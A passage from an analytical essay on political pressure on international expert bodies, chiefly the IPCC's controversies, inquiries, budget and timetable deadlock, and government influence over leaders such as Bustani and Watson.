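Three British inquiries reported in 2010. A House of Commons committee and a panel under the geologist Lord Oxburgh both cleared the scientists of dishonesty, although Oxburgh's panel was surprised that they had not worked more closely with statisticians. The longest inquiry, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, found that the scientists' rigour and honesty were "not in doubt" but that they had consistently failed to be open enough. Russell's team also downloaded public temperature data, wrote its own software in under two days and got results similar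 to the unit's. This answered the charge of manipulation better than any assurance of the scientists' honesty, because it did not depend on trusting Jones. Critics fairly questioned the independence of the Oxburgh and Russell inquiries, since the university had commissioned both, but this did not affect the temperature test.

Days before the Copenhagen conference, Saudi Arabia's chief negotiator, Mohammad al-Sabban, told the BBC that the emails appeared to show no relationship between human activity and climate change. Nothing in the emails supported that claim. At the conference, his delegation called for an independent inquiry, which was a reasonable request, although al-Sabban had already stated his conclusion publicly.

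### How the glacier error passed review

The IPCC's next problem came from its own error. Its fourth assessment, published in 2007, said in the chapter on Asia that the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if warming continued at the current rate. Large glaciers cannot melt nearly that fast. The chapter cited a report by WWF, a conservation group, which had taken the date from a magazine interview with a glaciologist.

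The IPCC keeps a record of reviewers' comments and authors' replies, so the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) could trace what had gone wrong. None of the six experts who reviewed the first draft of the passage criticised it. On the second draft, one reviewer noticed that the glaciers were predicted to vanish by 2035 in one sentence and to shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year in the next. The authors' note on this comment was "Missed to clarify this one". Another reviewer, Hayley Fowler, wrote that some glaciers in the western Himalaya seemed to be growing, and supplied references. The authors replied that they could not get hold of the references and would consider them for the final version. They did not change the text, and the review editors let it pass.

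The Indian government did better, objecting to the claim in the draft summary for policymakers as a "very drastic conclusion" that needed a reference or should be removed. The writing team took out the boxes containing it, but nobody made sure that the authors corrected the chapter too. Although governments often use review to dilute inconvenient findings, here it kept an error out of the pages that officials were most likely to read.

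The number of review comments was part of the problem. The report on climate impacts, which included the Asia chapter, drew 22,205 expert comments on its first draft and almost 15,000 expert and government comments on its second. An author working through hundreds of comments to a deadline will miss some good ones.

The IPCC's leadership made matters worse. In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper arguing that Himalayan glaciers were not retreating abnormally, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". He had grounds to disagree, because the paper understated the region's ice loss, but the IPCC's own figure was much further from the truth and he had not checked it. The IPCC did not express regret for the error until 20 January 2010, after glaciologists had traced its origins. By then many newspapers were treating the error and the emails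 as a single scandal.

### The InterAcademy Council's review

In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. A twelve-member committee led by the economist Harold Shapiro had about four months to complete the review. It took evidence from more than 400 people, including critics such as John Christy, an American climate scientist. The committee did not examine the science itself (PBS, *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat*, 2010). This limited what the review could settle, but a Dutch government agency had already checked the impacts report and found that the errors did not change its main conclusions.

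Shapiro's committee thought the assessment process had been "successful overall", but found faults at almost every stage:

- Nobody had published criteria for choosing authors, and some scientists in developing countries thought their governments picked nominees for political reasons.
- Authors had the last word on their own chapters, and review editors did not always make them explain why they had rejected a comment.
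- Authors seldom labelled sources that had not been through peer review, although the rules required it.
- The summary of the impacts report gave "high confidence" to some claims with little evidence behind them. Others were so vague that almost nothing could have proved them wrong.
- The IPCC made its main decisions at annual meetings, which was too slow for correcting a mistake in public.

The committee did not want the IPCC to ban sources that had not been peer reviewed. In the third assessment, journal articles made up 84 per cent of the references on physical science but only 36 per cent of those on how to cut emissions. Much of what is known about energy use and farming comes from agencies, companies and development banks. A ban would have prevented the glacier error, but it would have left large gaps in the reports.

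The InterAcademy Council also criticised IPCC leaders who had seemed to promote particular climate policies, warning that "straying into advocacy can only hurt IPCC's credibility". It recommended limiting the chair's term to one assessment.

Between 2010 and 2012 the IPCC adopted much of what the reviewers recommended, but it was more willing to change how its scientists worked than to share control with outsiders. It agreed a procedure for correcting errors, a conflict-of-interest policy, a communications strategy and new guidance on expressing uncertainty, and it ruled out blogs, social media and broadcasts as sources. It also set up an executive committee, but filled it with its own officers and left out the three independent members the reviewers had wanted as an outside check. Pachauri stayed on as chair until 2015.

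### What happened to public trust?

Several pollsters asked about climate change before and after the emails became public. The Pew Research Center asked Americans whether there was solid evidence that the earth was warming. Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities asked whether global warming was happening and whether people trusted scientists as a source of information about it. Populus, a British firm polling for the BBC, asked whether science had established that climate change was largely man-made, and compared the answers with an earlier poll. Jon Krosnick of Stanford University asked about trust in scientists who study the environment.

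| Survey | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, US: solid evidence of warming | 71% (April 2008) | 57% (30 September to 4 October 2009; 1,500 adults) |
| Yale and George Mason, US: warming is happening | 71% (autumn 2008; 2,164 adults) | 57% (24 December 2009 to 3 January 2010; 1,001 adults) |
| Yale and George Mason, US: trust scientists | 83% (same survey) | 74% (same survey) |
| Populus, Britain: established as largely man-made | 41% (November 2009) | 26% (3 to 4 February 2010; 1,001 adults) |
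| Stanford, US: trust environmental scientists at least moderately | 68% (2008) | 71% (June 2010; 1,000 adults) |

Most of the American decline in belief had evidently happened before the emails were published and so had another cause, although the Yale figures alone make the emails look responsible. Pew recorded the same drop as Yale, from 71 to 57 per cent, and finished its interviews more than a month before anyone published an email. The match is partly a coincidence, because the two questions differ in wording. In a 2012 paper, the political scientists Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal blamed the recession, arguing that people worried about their jobs find it easier to doubt a problem that would be expensive to fix.

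The fall in trust is better evidence of damage, because it concerns the scientists themselves. In their Yale survey, Leiserowitz and colleagues found that 29 per cent of Americans had heard of the email controversy, and that about half of those who had followed it said it had lowered their trust in scientists. Most of the loss was among political conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. These answers are weak evidence that the emails caused the distrust, though, because people who never trusted climate scientists may name the emails as their reason.

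Krosnick found no loss of trust. Only 9 per cent of his respondents both knew about the emails and thought they showed that climate scientists should not be trusted, and 13 per cent said the same about the flaws in IPCC reports. His poll came five months after Yale's, so trust may have dipped and recovered in between, or the two polls' questions may have measured different things.

The British polls are the best evidence that the scandals mattered. The first finished before the hackers published anything, and the second took place only three months later, just after the glacier story. But the Copenhagen conference had just ended badly and Britain was having its coldest winter in about thirty years, which could also have affected the results. Among those who had heard about flaws in climate science, 73 per cent told Populus that the stories had not changed their view of the risks.

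The emails and the glacier error probably reduced trust in climate scientists somewhat, mostly among people already inclined to doubt them. In the Yale surveys, belief that warming was happening had risen to 61 per cent by June 2010 and 70 per cent by March 2016. Apart from Krosnick's question, these polls are about climate change and scientists in general, so they measure the IPCC's reputation only indirectly.

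### The Energy Department's rival assessment

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published its own review of climate science. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen its five authors, including Christy and McKitrick, all of whom were known for disputing mainstream conclusions. On the same day the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) drew on the review in a proposal to revoke its 2009 "endangerment finding", the official conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health. American climate regulation depended on that finding.

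The rival report had five authors, while an IPCC assessment has hundreds and goes through several rounds of review. A small group can still be right, and the report did engage with the evidence. The department also invited public comments on it. But *Factchecks*, a series by the climate news site Carbon Brief, counted more than 100 false or misleading claims in the report after asking scientists to check it. For example, the report dismissed warming projections as exaggerated because some climate models are too sensitive to carbon dioxide. Veronika Eyring, a climate modeller, told Carbon Brief that the IPCC had already accounted for these biases in its projections. A separate group of 85 scientists called the claims "misleading or outright wrong", according to the Associated Press (2026).

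The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued, arguing that Wright had set up the group in secret and without the balance of views that American law requires of federal advisory committees. Wright dissolved the group in September 2025, soon after the comment period ended, so it never officially responded to the thousands of comments. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law.

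The EPA revoked the endangerment finding in February 2026 anyway. Its final decision left out the department's scientific case, as the Associated Press reported, and relied mainly on an argument about what the Clean Air Act allows the agency to regulate. The rival assessment failed as science and provided little legal support, but the administration got the policy it wanted without having to prove the IPCC wrong.

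### The claim that the IPCC withdrew its projections

On 16 May 2026 President Trump said that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. He was referring to RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario that climate modellers had used since about 2011. It is named for the extra 8.5 watts of heating per square metre that it projects by 2100. In 2013 the IPCC estimated that such emissions would warm the world about 4.3°C by the last two decades of the century.

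In April 2026, scientists published a new set of climate scenarios in which the highest was lower than before. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, explain that the scenarios came from a modelling project under the World Climate Research Programme. The IPCC commented on the draft but had no more say than any other reviewer. The scientists judged the old top scenario implausible because renewable energy had become cheaper, governments had adopted climate policies and emissions had grown more slowly. They also dropped the lowest scenarios because it is now too late to keep warming from passing 1.5°C. The new high scenario still leads to about 3.3°C of warming in 2100.

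Trump's post had a legitimate complaint behind it. Some researchers had described RCP8.5 as "business as usual". Detlef van Vuuren, a leading scenario designer, told McSweeney and colleagues that this was incorrect because the scenario had never been a likely outcome. In 2017 two scientists had pointed out that it required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which they called exceptionally unlikely. They published this specific criticism in a journal, and the field eventually moved toward their view. Trump presented that change as a confession by the IPCC, which had not made the change.

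The IPCC replied on 20 May that it does not own the scenarios, run models or do its own research. This was accurate but left out some relevant history. The IPCC had published its own emissions scenarios in 2000, and an IPCC expert meeting later chose the set that included RCP8.5 from published work. Thinking of RCP8.5 as an IPCC scenario was therefore an understandable mistake.

The reply came four days after Trump's post, compared with the roughly two months the IPCC took to concede the glacier error after Pachauri's outburst. The quicker reply had no visible effect on Trump. On 23 November, after another round of UN climate talks had failed, he wrote that the IPCC had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" its climate science, according to Raw Story's *'GONE! GONE! GONE!' Trump posts baffling climate rant saying science was 'withdrawn'* (2026). The IPCC had withdrawn nothing. Yandell (2026),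 in *Trump Incorrectly Claims ‘Extreme’ Climate Science Was ‘Debunked’*, thinks he was most likely distorting the same scenarios again. The claim had been corrected six months earlier, so repeating it was no longer an honest mistake. It is too early to tell whether the claim has changed many minds.

### Did governments stop using the reports?

The attacks mostly failed. Disputes over who should cut emissions and who should pay are enough to explain why the Copenhagen conference produced no binding treaty. The accord reached there, a month after the hackers published the emails, still accepted "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. In 2015 the governments that adopted the Paris Agreement asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C of warming. According to the IPCC, its latest full assessment, finished in 2023, fed directly into the first official review of progress under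 that agreement.

Opponents of the EPA's endangerment finding, including the states of Texas and Virginia, petitioned the agency to reconsider it. They objected that the finding relied partly on IPCC reports, and they cited the emails and the glacier error. The EPA rejected the petitions in July 2010, and a federal appeals court upheld the finding in 2012. After examining the errors one by one, the agency and the court found that the main conclusions did not depend on them.

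The United States has since turned against the IPCC, and announced in January 2026 that it would leave. The attacks on the IPCC's credibility probably did not cause this. Trump was hostile to climate policy long before the dispute over RCP8.5, and his administration seems to have used the criticism mainly to justify decisions it would have made anyway.

### The effect on the IPCC's procedures

Critics had the most influence on the IPCC when they could point to a specific problem. The accusations against Santer exposed a gap in the rules, and the glacier error exposed weak review. The IPCC acted on both. The false claims of 2026 did not identify any problem it could fix.

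Tighter procedures also have drawbacks, however. Edwards and Schneider warned in 1997 that the IPCC could become an inflexible bureaucracy by protecting itself from accusations of political capture. Drafts of the fourth assessment already drew 90,000 comments, and authors must document a response to each. Some people who gave evidence to the InterAcademy Council feared that campaigners with strong views would organise to overwhelm the reviewers. An opponent who cannot find a real error could then submit so many comments that the authors are more likely to miss one.

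## How can governments stall or underfund a panel from inside?

Member governments have slowed the IPCC's work more by withholding agreement than its critics have by attacking its reputation. Between January 2024 and October 2026, they failed six times to agree on when the main reports of the current assessment would appear. By late 2026, the dispute had nearly left the IPCC without permission to spend its own money, and the United States had withdrawn. States can also weaken UN-funded investigations through the committee that negotiates the UN's budget.

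### The trust fund and the consensus rule

Delegates from the IPCC's 195 member countries meet in plenary about twice a year to approve its budget and work plan. Hundreds of scientists write the reports without pay, so the organisation is cheap to run. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* puts its annual budget at about $9 million. The money comes from a trust fund, and governments choose how much to pay into it. Most of the money helps people from developing countries and economies in transition attend meetings.

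In 2025 the fund took in 3.8 million Swiss francs and spent 6.9 million, according to the secretariat's figures in IPCC (2026). That left the fund with 14.7 million at the start of 2026. If contributions stay at that level and spending goes ahead as planned, the money will run out by the end of 2028, before the current cycle is over. The secretariat also costed a plan for operating on 3.8 million a year. From 2027 it would hold every meeting online and stop editing, translating and printing the reports.

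Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate quoted in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December budget talks, explained that the IPCC secretariat may not spend the money it has on everyday work, author meetings or plenaries without an approved budget. A government that has never given the IPCC anything can therefore delay the spending of everyone else's donations by objecting to the budget.

A government can stall or underfund a panel from inside because the plenary works by consensus. The rules call for "all best endeavors" to reach consensus and allow a vote on procedural matters if that fails, but the plenary has kept seeking consensus on the timetable and the budget. One likely reason is that members would argue over whether a timetable is procedural. Another is that a majority that outvoted India and Saudi Arabia would still need their cooperation later, when governments approve the summaries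 line by line. In March 2026, Saudi Arabia sought to remove the option of voting by asking for a rule that every decision, including procedural ones, must be by consensus, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026), an account from inside the closed meeting. The Netherlands opposed any extension of the consensus requirement.

### Six failures to agree on dates

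The seventh assessment cycle began in July 2023. Its three main reports will cover physical science, the impacts of climate change and how to adapt to them, and mitigation (cutting emissions). In the six previous cycles, governments took between seven and 23 months to agree on a timetable, according to an earlier Carbon Brief *Q&A*. In this cycle, they had still not agreed on one after more than three years.

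The dispute began in Istanbul in January 2024, in talks that ran through Friday night and well into Saturday (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 16–19 January 2024*, 2024). Governments agreed to publish a final synthesis in 2029 but set no dates for the three reports it will summarise. In Sofia that summer, the scientists leading the three working groups proposed finishing all three reports by August 2028, but governments again failed to agree.

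The third attempt, in Hangzhou in early 2025, overran by more than 30 hours, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025), and some small delegations went home before the final decisions. The plenary still approved the report outlines and allowed author recruitment to begin. In Lima that October, the working group leaders offered longer review periods and moved the mitigation report to September 2028. This offer also failed, although members approved enough money for work to continue in 2026.

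At the fifth meeting, in Bangkok in March 2026, both camps blocked progress at some point. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had left the timetable off the agenda because he saw no sign of flexibility. Saudi Arabia, India and others refused to proceed without it, and Saudi Arabia warned that waiting until October could leave the budget unapproved. India, Kenya, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and China then backed a task group that would prepare options for October. Panama, France, the Netherlands and other supporters of early publication rejected the idea. They had a reason, since many small island states had stayed away because the timetable was not on the agenda.

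In Addis Ababa in October, delegates narrowed seven proposals to four and then ran out of time. Skea suspended the meeting with neither a timetable nor a budget and called the result a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that session. The remaining proposals appear in Bomzan (2026), *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, an account from the Third World Network, an advocacy group that favours the slower timetable:

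| Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |
| May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |

All four would publish the physical science in spring 2028. The widest gap is over mitigation, and even there it is only ten months.

### Why ten months matter

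Governments will negotiate the conclusions of the second global stocktake at a climate summit in November 2028, which falls inside those ten months. The parties to the Paris Agreement hold a stocktake every five years to review their collective progress, and the result is meant to guide their next national targets. Information collection for the second stocktake began in November 2026, and its technical assessment runs from June 2027 to June 2028.

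IPCC scientists took part in the workshops of the first stocktake, which ended in 2023. Bill Hare, who heads the research group Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that the scientists could push back when countries made weak arguments. They helped establish that national pledges fell far short of the 1.5°C goal and that cutting emissions was fairly cheap. The cost finding came from the mitigation report, one of the two that the slower camp wants to publish after the summit.

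Early publication would help less than its supporters sometimes suggest. India pointed out in Addis Ababa that, according to even Skea's own paper, it was no longer feasible to finish all three reports before the technical assessment ends. The later two could at best inform the political negotiation. Matti Goldberg, a former UN climate secretariat official, thinks it is "already kind of late", because governments can object that they have no time to absorb such long reports.

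Governments could also use other sources, such as the UN Environment Programme's yearly reports on the gap between pledges and goals. These reports cover some of the same facts, but governments have not approved them line by line, so a country can dismiss them more easily.

### The case for later publication

India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have argued most loudly for publishing the second and third reports after the stocktake. They say governments with small staffs cannot properly review several long drafts at once. They also want a later cut-off date for research the reports may cite, because scientists in poorer countries find it harder to get published. Patricia Nying'uro, who handles IPCC matters for Kenya's government, said the faster schedule left developing countries too little time to "conduct research, publish their findings and have meaningful input".

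India also points out that recent assessment cycles have lasted about seven years, while the stocktake comes every five. It therefore expects the next cycle's reports to miss the 2033 stocktake whatever happens now. Members noticed this mismatch in 2017 and set up a group to resolve it, but the group also ended in deadlock.

The dates of earlier cycles give some support to the complaint about haste. The fourth assessment took five years and one month from the start of the cycle to the mitigation report, the fifth took six years, and the sixth, which the pandemic disrupted, took six and a half. The seventh would take five years and two months if the report were published in September 2028, and six years if it were published in July 2029. Luxembourg argued in Hangzhou that the proposed schedule was not rushed compared with the fifth assessment's, but the proposed schedule was about a year shorter.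 Saint Kitts and Nevis gave a better reply, noting that this cycle includes fewer special reports.

Many of the countries with the least capacity want the reports early, which weakens the argument from capacity. The Alliance of Small Island States and the Least Developed Countries both pushed for 2028, according to Basu (2026), *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*. But these groups were not unanimous. When Skea tried to drop the task group in Bangkok, 16 countries, including Angola, Burundi, Guinea and Tanzania, objected and asked for the earlier text back. A Pacific climate envoy who complained about "a handful of countries" therefore understated the opposition.

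### The charge of obstruction

France has accused unnamed countries of trying to slow the reports "arbitrarily". Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", since some countries benefit if the reports come late, but she considers some of the points about inclusion legitimate. Three anonymous delegates said in a Climate Home report, carried by the Pacific news service PINA, that China and some richer developing countries seemed to want the reports kept out of the stocktake for fear of pressure to cut emissions. This is plausible, but the delegates were guessing at other governments' motives.

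The countries' conduct is better evidence. In Lima, the slower camp was offered longer reviews, which answered part of the complaint about capacity, but did not accept them. In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia and India also resisted recording in the minutes how many countries had supported each position. India argued that numbers do not matter when decisions need consensus. That is logically correct, but leaving the numbers out makes it harder for outsiders to see who is blocking what. Germany and France wanted speakers named, and the minutes of three sessions remained unapproved as a result. Daniela Schmidt, a former IPCC author, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reports some countries have delayed approving the IPCC budget* that it may be time to "declare that most agree and who blocks".

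None of this shows whether Kenya and Saudi Arabia have the same motives, and they may well differ. The IPCC could test this by offering governments that want a slower timetable the help they say they lack. It could pay for extra reviewers, or for more of the briefings it sometimes holds before plenaries, which cost about 530,000 francs each when held in person. If a government accepted the help and then agreed to 2028, that would show its concern about capacity was sincere. A government that still refused would need a reason other than capacity.

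### The partial budget of December 2026

The budget and the timetable became linked because the proposed timetables start to diverge in 2027. Until the end of 2026 they all needed the same author meetings, so the plenary could approve one year's work at a time. From 2027, a budget that pays for a particular meeting or review may favour one timetable over another, and some countries objected to budget proposals for this reason. The objection was reasonable, but it also gave leverage to the countries that wanted a slower timetable, because a shutdown would have delayed the reports and so hurt mainly the countries that wanted them early.

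The plenary resumed online on 1 December and agreed on a partial budget for 2027 early on 4 December. In March Skea had told Inside Climate News that he had no "existential angst" about the IPCC's finances. By December he was calling the situation "existential" and the deal a "severe compromise". The IPCC announced that it could continue work on all its planned reports. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called this "misleading", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). He said the work could continue, but "under very difficult conditions".

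Members again postponed the decision on the timetable, this time to a plenary in Singapore in March 2027 that must also approve a special report on cities. Skea had said that publishing everything in 2028 would require a decision by the end of 2026. If he was right, the governments that wanted a slower schedule have already got one through delay, without persuading the others. But he had an interest in making the deadline sound firm, so it may be somewhat flexible.

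Online meetings are cheaper, but this one was hard for many African countries to join. More than 30 of them had warned the secretariat about unreliable electricity and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten managed to take part. If the deadlock and the shortage of money push more meetings online, the countries whose participation the slower camp wants to protect will be among the first unable to attend.

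### The American withdrawal

The United States began to pull out well before President Trump announced the formal withdrawal in January 2026. It sent no delegation to the February 2025 plenary in Hangzhou, the first it had missed. NASA also ended the contract for staff who supported the mitigation group, whose co-chair, Kate Calvin, was then the agency's chief scientist.

The IPCC's trust fund has shrunk by roughly 30 per cent in recent years, which Inside Climate News attributes to the loss of American money and uneven support from other countries. It is unclear how much of the fall is due to the loss of American money. By June 2026 the IPCC had received only 19 per cent of its approved budget for the year, according to an IPCC official cited by PINA. The secretariat has frozen a vacant post and cut staff travel. South Korea has promised to double its contribution and Sweden to raise its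 own by 150 per cent, but Britain said in March that it was reviewing how much it gives.

American scientists have mostly stayed involved. When their government stopped nominating authors, a group of American universities did so instead. About 50 Americans were still authors or reviewers in March 2026, according to e-mc2.gr's copy of the Inside Climate News article, and Calvin was still co-chairing her group.

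Losing a large donor has so far done less damage than the deadlock. The fund's deficit in 2025 was 3.1 million francs, which a few rich governments could easily cover. A member can block decisions even if it pays nothing, but it loses that power if it leaves. The departure may also have done political damage. Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia argues that the countries resisting the faster timetable are gaining influence because global climate politics lacks leadership.

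### The UN budget committee

Investigations that the UN itself funds can lose staff and money during its budget process. When the Human Rights Council creates an investigation, the UN's regular budget normally covers it. The Secretary-General estimates how many investigators, lawyers and analysts the work needs. A committee of financial experts reviews the request and may recommend fewer posts. The General Assembly's Fifth Committee, which includes all 193 member states, then negotiates the final figure, usually by consensus.

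A government that failed to block an investigation by vote can still weaken it in budget negotiations. These are held behind closed doors, where the government can ask for fewer posts, citing the need to save money, while the investigation's supporters are also bargaining for other things. In 2018, for example, diplomats said that China and Russia were pressing to cut human rights posts in UN peacekeeping missions. Such bargaining is hard to trace because the final resolution gives the amount approved but not which governments pushed to reduce it.

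Ethiopia tried the same route openly, and asked for much more than a small cut. In December 2021 the Human Rights Council voted 21 to 15, with 11 abstentions, to create a commission of three experts on abuses in the war that had begun in Ethiopia's Tigray region. Ethiopia, which had opposed the commission, asked the Fifth Committee in March 2022 to give it no money. That would have left the experts with a mandate but no staff. The committee rejected the proposal by 66 votes to 27, with 39 abstentions. Because 100 of the 193 member states abstained or did not vote, the commission's funding depended on about a third of the membership.

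The UN commission on Ethiopia reported in September 2022 that it had reasonable grounds to believe that both government and Tigrayan forces had committed war crimes. It also said a shortage of time and staff had limited what it could investigate. The Human Rights Council renewed its mandate that October by 21 votes to 19. A year later no government proposed another renewal, so the commission closed.

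## How can governments control a panel's leaders, members and wording?

A government can try to change what a panel publishes without changing its mandate or funding. It can replace the panel's head, influence who sits on it or bargain over its text. In April 2002 the United States helped unseat the heads of the IPCC and the OPCW, three days apart. Governments can influence UN sanctions panels less visibly, through appointments. They have the most open control over the IPCC's summaries, which they approve line by line, though many scientists and officials think this approval strengthens the findings.

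### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first director-general. In May 2000 the member states, including the United States, reappointed him by acclamation for a second term, due to end in May 2005. By January 2002 the US government wanted him to leave the post.

The United States and four allies first asked Brazil to help remove Bustani quietly, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002), but this failed. Bustani recalls in *To Ousted Boss, Arms Watchdog Was Seen as an Obstacle in Iraq* (Simons, 2013) that John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, came to his office and gave him 24 hours to resign. In March the United States put a no-confidence motion to the OPCW's Executive Council. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed it and 18 abstained.

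The United States then called a special session of all the member states, where abstentions did not count and a motion needed only two-thirds of the votes cast for or against. The Council motion had needed two-thirds of all Council members, so each abstention had worked like a vote against. On 22 April the special session dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Those 48 countries were slightly fewer than half of the states that took part and about a third of the OPCW's 145 members.

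The United States accused Bustani of mismanaging the budget, hiding information from member states and destroying staff morale. It also said he had threatened punitive inspections in five countries that had complained to him. An American official told Brugger that the final provocation was his attempt to remove his Australian deputy. The OPCW was short of money and could afford only 55 per cent of its planned inspections that year, but Bustani blamed "chronic underfunding" and said the United States had imposed too small a budget. The United States, which paid 22 per cent of that budget, was behind with its dues. According to an OPCW official, it had hinted that it would not pay the rest if he stayed. Some countries may therefore have voted against him to keep the organisation solvent.

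Bustani's own explanation is that Washington saw him as an obstacle to its plans for Iraq, which it invaded in March 2003. In its paper against him, the State Department did complain that he had offered OPCW inspectors to the UN for work in Iraq despite objections from member states. This shows that his approach to Iraq was one of the American grievances, but not that it was the decisive one.

Before the votes, the OPCW's legal adviser had concluded that member states could not remove a director-general in mid-term, according to the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002). The adviser worked for Bustani, so the opinion was not independent. After his dismissal, Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision that no tribunal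 could review. The judges disagreed and set the dismissal aside in *Judgment No. 2232* (July 2003). They called the stated reasons "extremely vague" and found that Bustani had never had a hearing before an independent body. They wrote that members might be able to dismiss a head for grave misconduct, but only after a fair procedure. If members could do so at will, officials would be vulnerable to political pressure.

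The judges did not decide whether the American charges were true. An outside audit could have tested the financial charges, but the special session voted on a motion that cited only a "lack of confidence". The tribunal awarded Bustani his salary up to May 2005 and 50,000 euros for moral injury. He had not asked for his job back, which member states had given to Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina a year earlier. The OPCW had to pay the award, so the United States got the change of leader it wanted at little cost to itself.

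### The replacement of Robert Watson

Robert Watson, an American atmospheric scientist, was the IPCC's second chair and spoke bluntly about the dangers of burning fossil fuels. On 6 February 2001, weeks after George W. Bush became president, ExxonMobil lobbyist Randy Randol sent a memo to the White House's environmental office, according to Climate Files' *2001 ExxonMobil’s Randol Memo to White House on IPCC Team*. "Can Watson be replaced now, at the request of the U.S.?" he asked. He also wanted the administration to keep supporters of Bill Clinton and Al Gore out of decisions at IPCC meetings. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, obtained the memo under freedom of information law and published it in *Confidential Papers Show Exxon Hand in White House Move* in April 2002.

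The United States did not renominate Watson. On 19 April the IPCC's members elected Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, by 76 votes to Watson's 49, with seven for a Brazilian candidate. According to a passage quoted in All Our Yesterdays' *April 19, 2002* (2022), diplomats told the Guardian that the United States had campaigned behind the scenes to turn developing countries against Watson.

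The head of the American delegation denied any campaign. In CBS News' *U.S. Scientist Booted Off Climate Panel*, he says that the United States was for Pachauri, not against Watson, and that it was time to give developing countries a chance. The United States had only one vote, and developing countries had good reasons of their own to vote for Pachauri. None of them had yet held the post, and India had nominated him in September 2001, well before the memo became public. Developing countries also rejected a late British proposal that the two men share the post.

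Both explanations are probably true. Physics Today's *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (2002) reports that delegates gave three reasons for the American vote: it pleased India, it let Washington claim to be helping developing countries, and, most important, an IPCC without an American chair would have less influence in American politics. The last reason fits ExxonMobil's request, but the memo does not prove that the White House acted because of it. It is also unclear whether American lobbying decided the election, since fourteen of Pachauri's supporters would have had to switch to Watson to change the result.

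If ExxonMobil wanted a less outspoken IPCC, it did not get one. Soon after his election, Pachauri said the world needed to go far beyond the emission cuts in the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of the time, and reviewers later criticised IPCC leaders for appearing to promote particular policies. An IPCC chair has little control over the panel's findings, which hundreds of volunteer scientists write and review. A government may gain much more by replacing the OPCW's director-general, who runs a permanent staff of inspectors.

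### Who sits on the panel?

Governments can weaken UN sanctions panels through their membership because the panels are small and their mandates are short. The Secretary-General proposes experts to the relevant sanctions committee, where any of the fifteen members can hold up an appointment. The mandate keeps running during the delay, so a three-month hold uses up a quarter of a one-year mandate. After the UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025, Russia and China kept the revived Iran panel without any experts until its mandate ran out. The threat of an objection may also affect who gets proposed, because UN officials who want a panel to start on time have a reason to avoid candidates known for accusing powerful governments.

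Custom reserved most seats on the North Korea panel for particular countries. Russia and China, whose conduct the panel was investigating, therefore each had a national on it. The experts adopted their reports by consensus, so each of them had a say over the text. When Russia pressed for changes to a finished report in 2018, other governments noticed. But an expert who objects during drafting can keep a finding out without outsiders learning that it existed.

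Large scientific panels are harder to pack. For the IPCC's sixth assessment, governments and observer organisations made 2,858 nominations and the scientists on the IPCC's Bureau chose 721 authors, so about three in four nominations failed. But the political scientist Peter Haas, quoted in Carr and Rubenstein's *Challenges to Authority*, thinks governments designed the IPCC to keep science "on a tight leash" by controlling the selection of scientists. The climate scientist John Christy complains that governments nominate people they can count on to agree with national policy. Carr and Rubenstein reply that the United States supplied many authors when it had no national climate policy.

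Authors' nationality may influence a report's wording even when no government gives orders. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, studied the 4,954 comments that governments submitted on the draft summary of the IPCC's 2022 mitigation report. They matched comments to the IPCC authors responsible for each passage and checked whether the text had changed. Authors acted on 31 per cent of the comments on average, but on 37 per cent of those from the United States and Germany and 43 per cent of those from Australia, all of which had many authors. Overall, authors were more likely to act on comments from their own country.

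Crippa and Bayer do not think governments pressured authors, because authors who worked for governments did not favour their own government's comments. They suspect that academics do so in the hope of official appointments and research money. Their own experiment gives some reason for doubt, because IPCC authors who were asked to judge comments from randomly chosen governments did not favour their own. Crippa and Bayer answer that real authors decide in teams and can justify a choice by pointing to the full report, which makes favouritism easier to hide. That may be right, but they offer it to explain why their most controlled test found no favouritism. Countries with many climate scientists may also write better comments, which could account for some of the raw difference. Belgium and Saint Lucia did well with few or no compatriots among the authors.

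Employers can create similar ties on AI panels and at the IPCC. About 6 per cent of authors on the IPCC's 2022 mitigation report worked in the private sector, some for Saudi Aramco and Chevron.

### How governments approve a summary line by line

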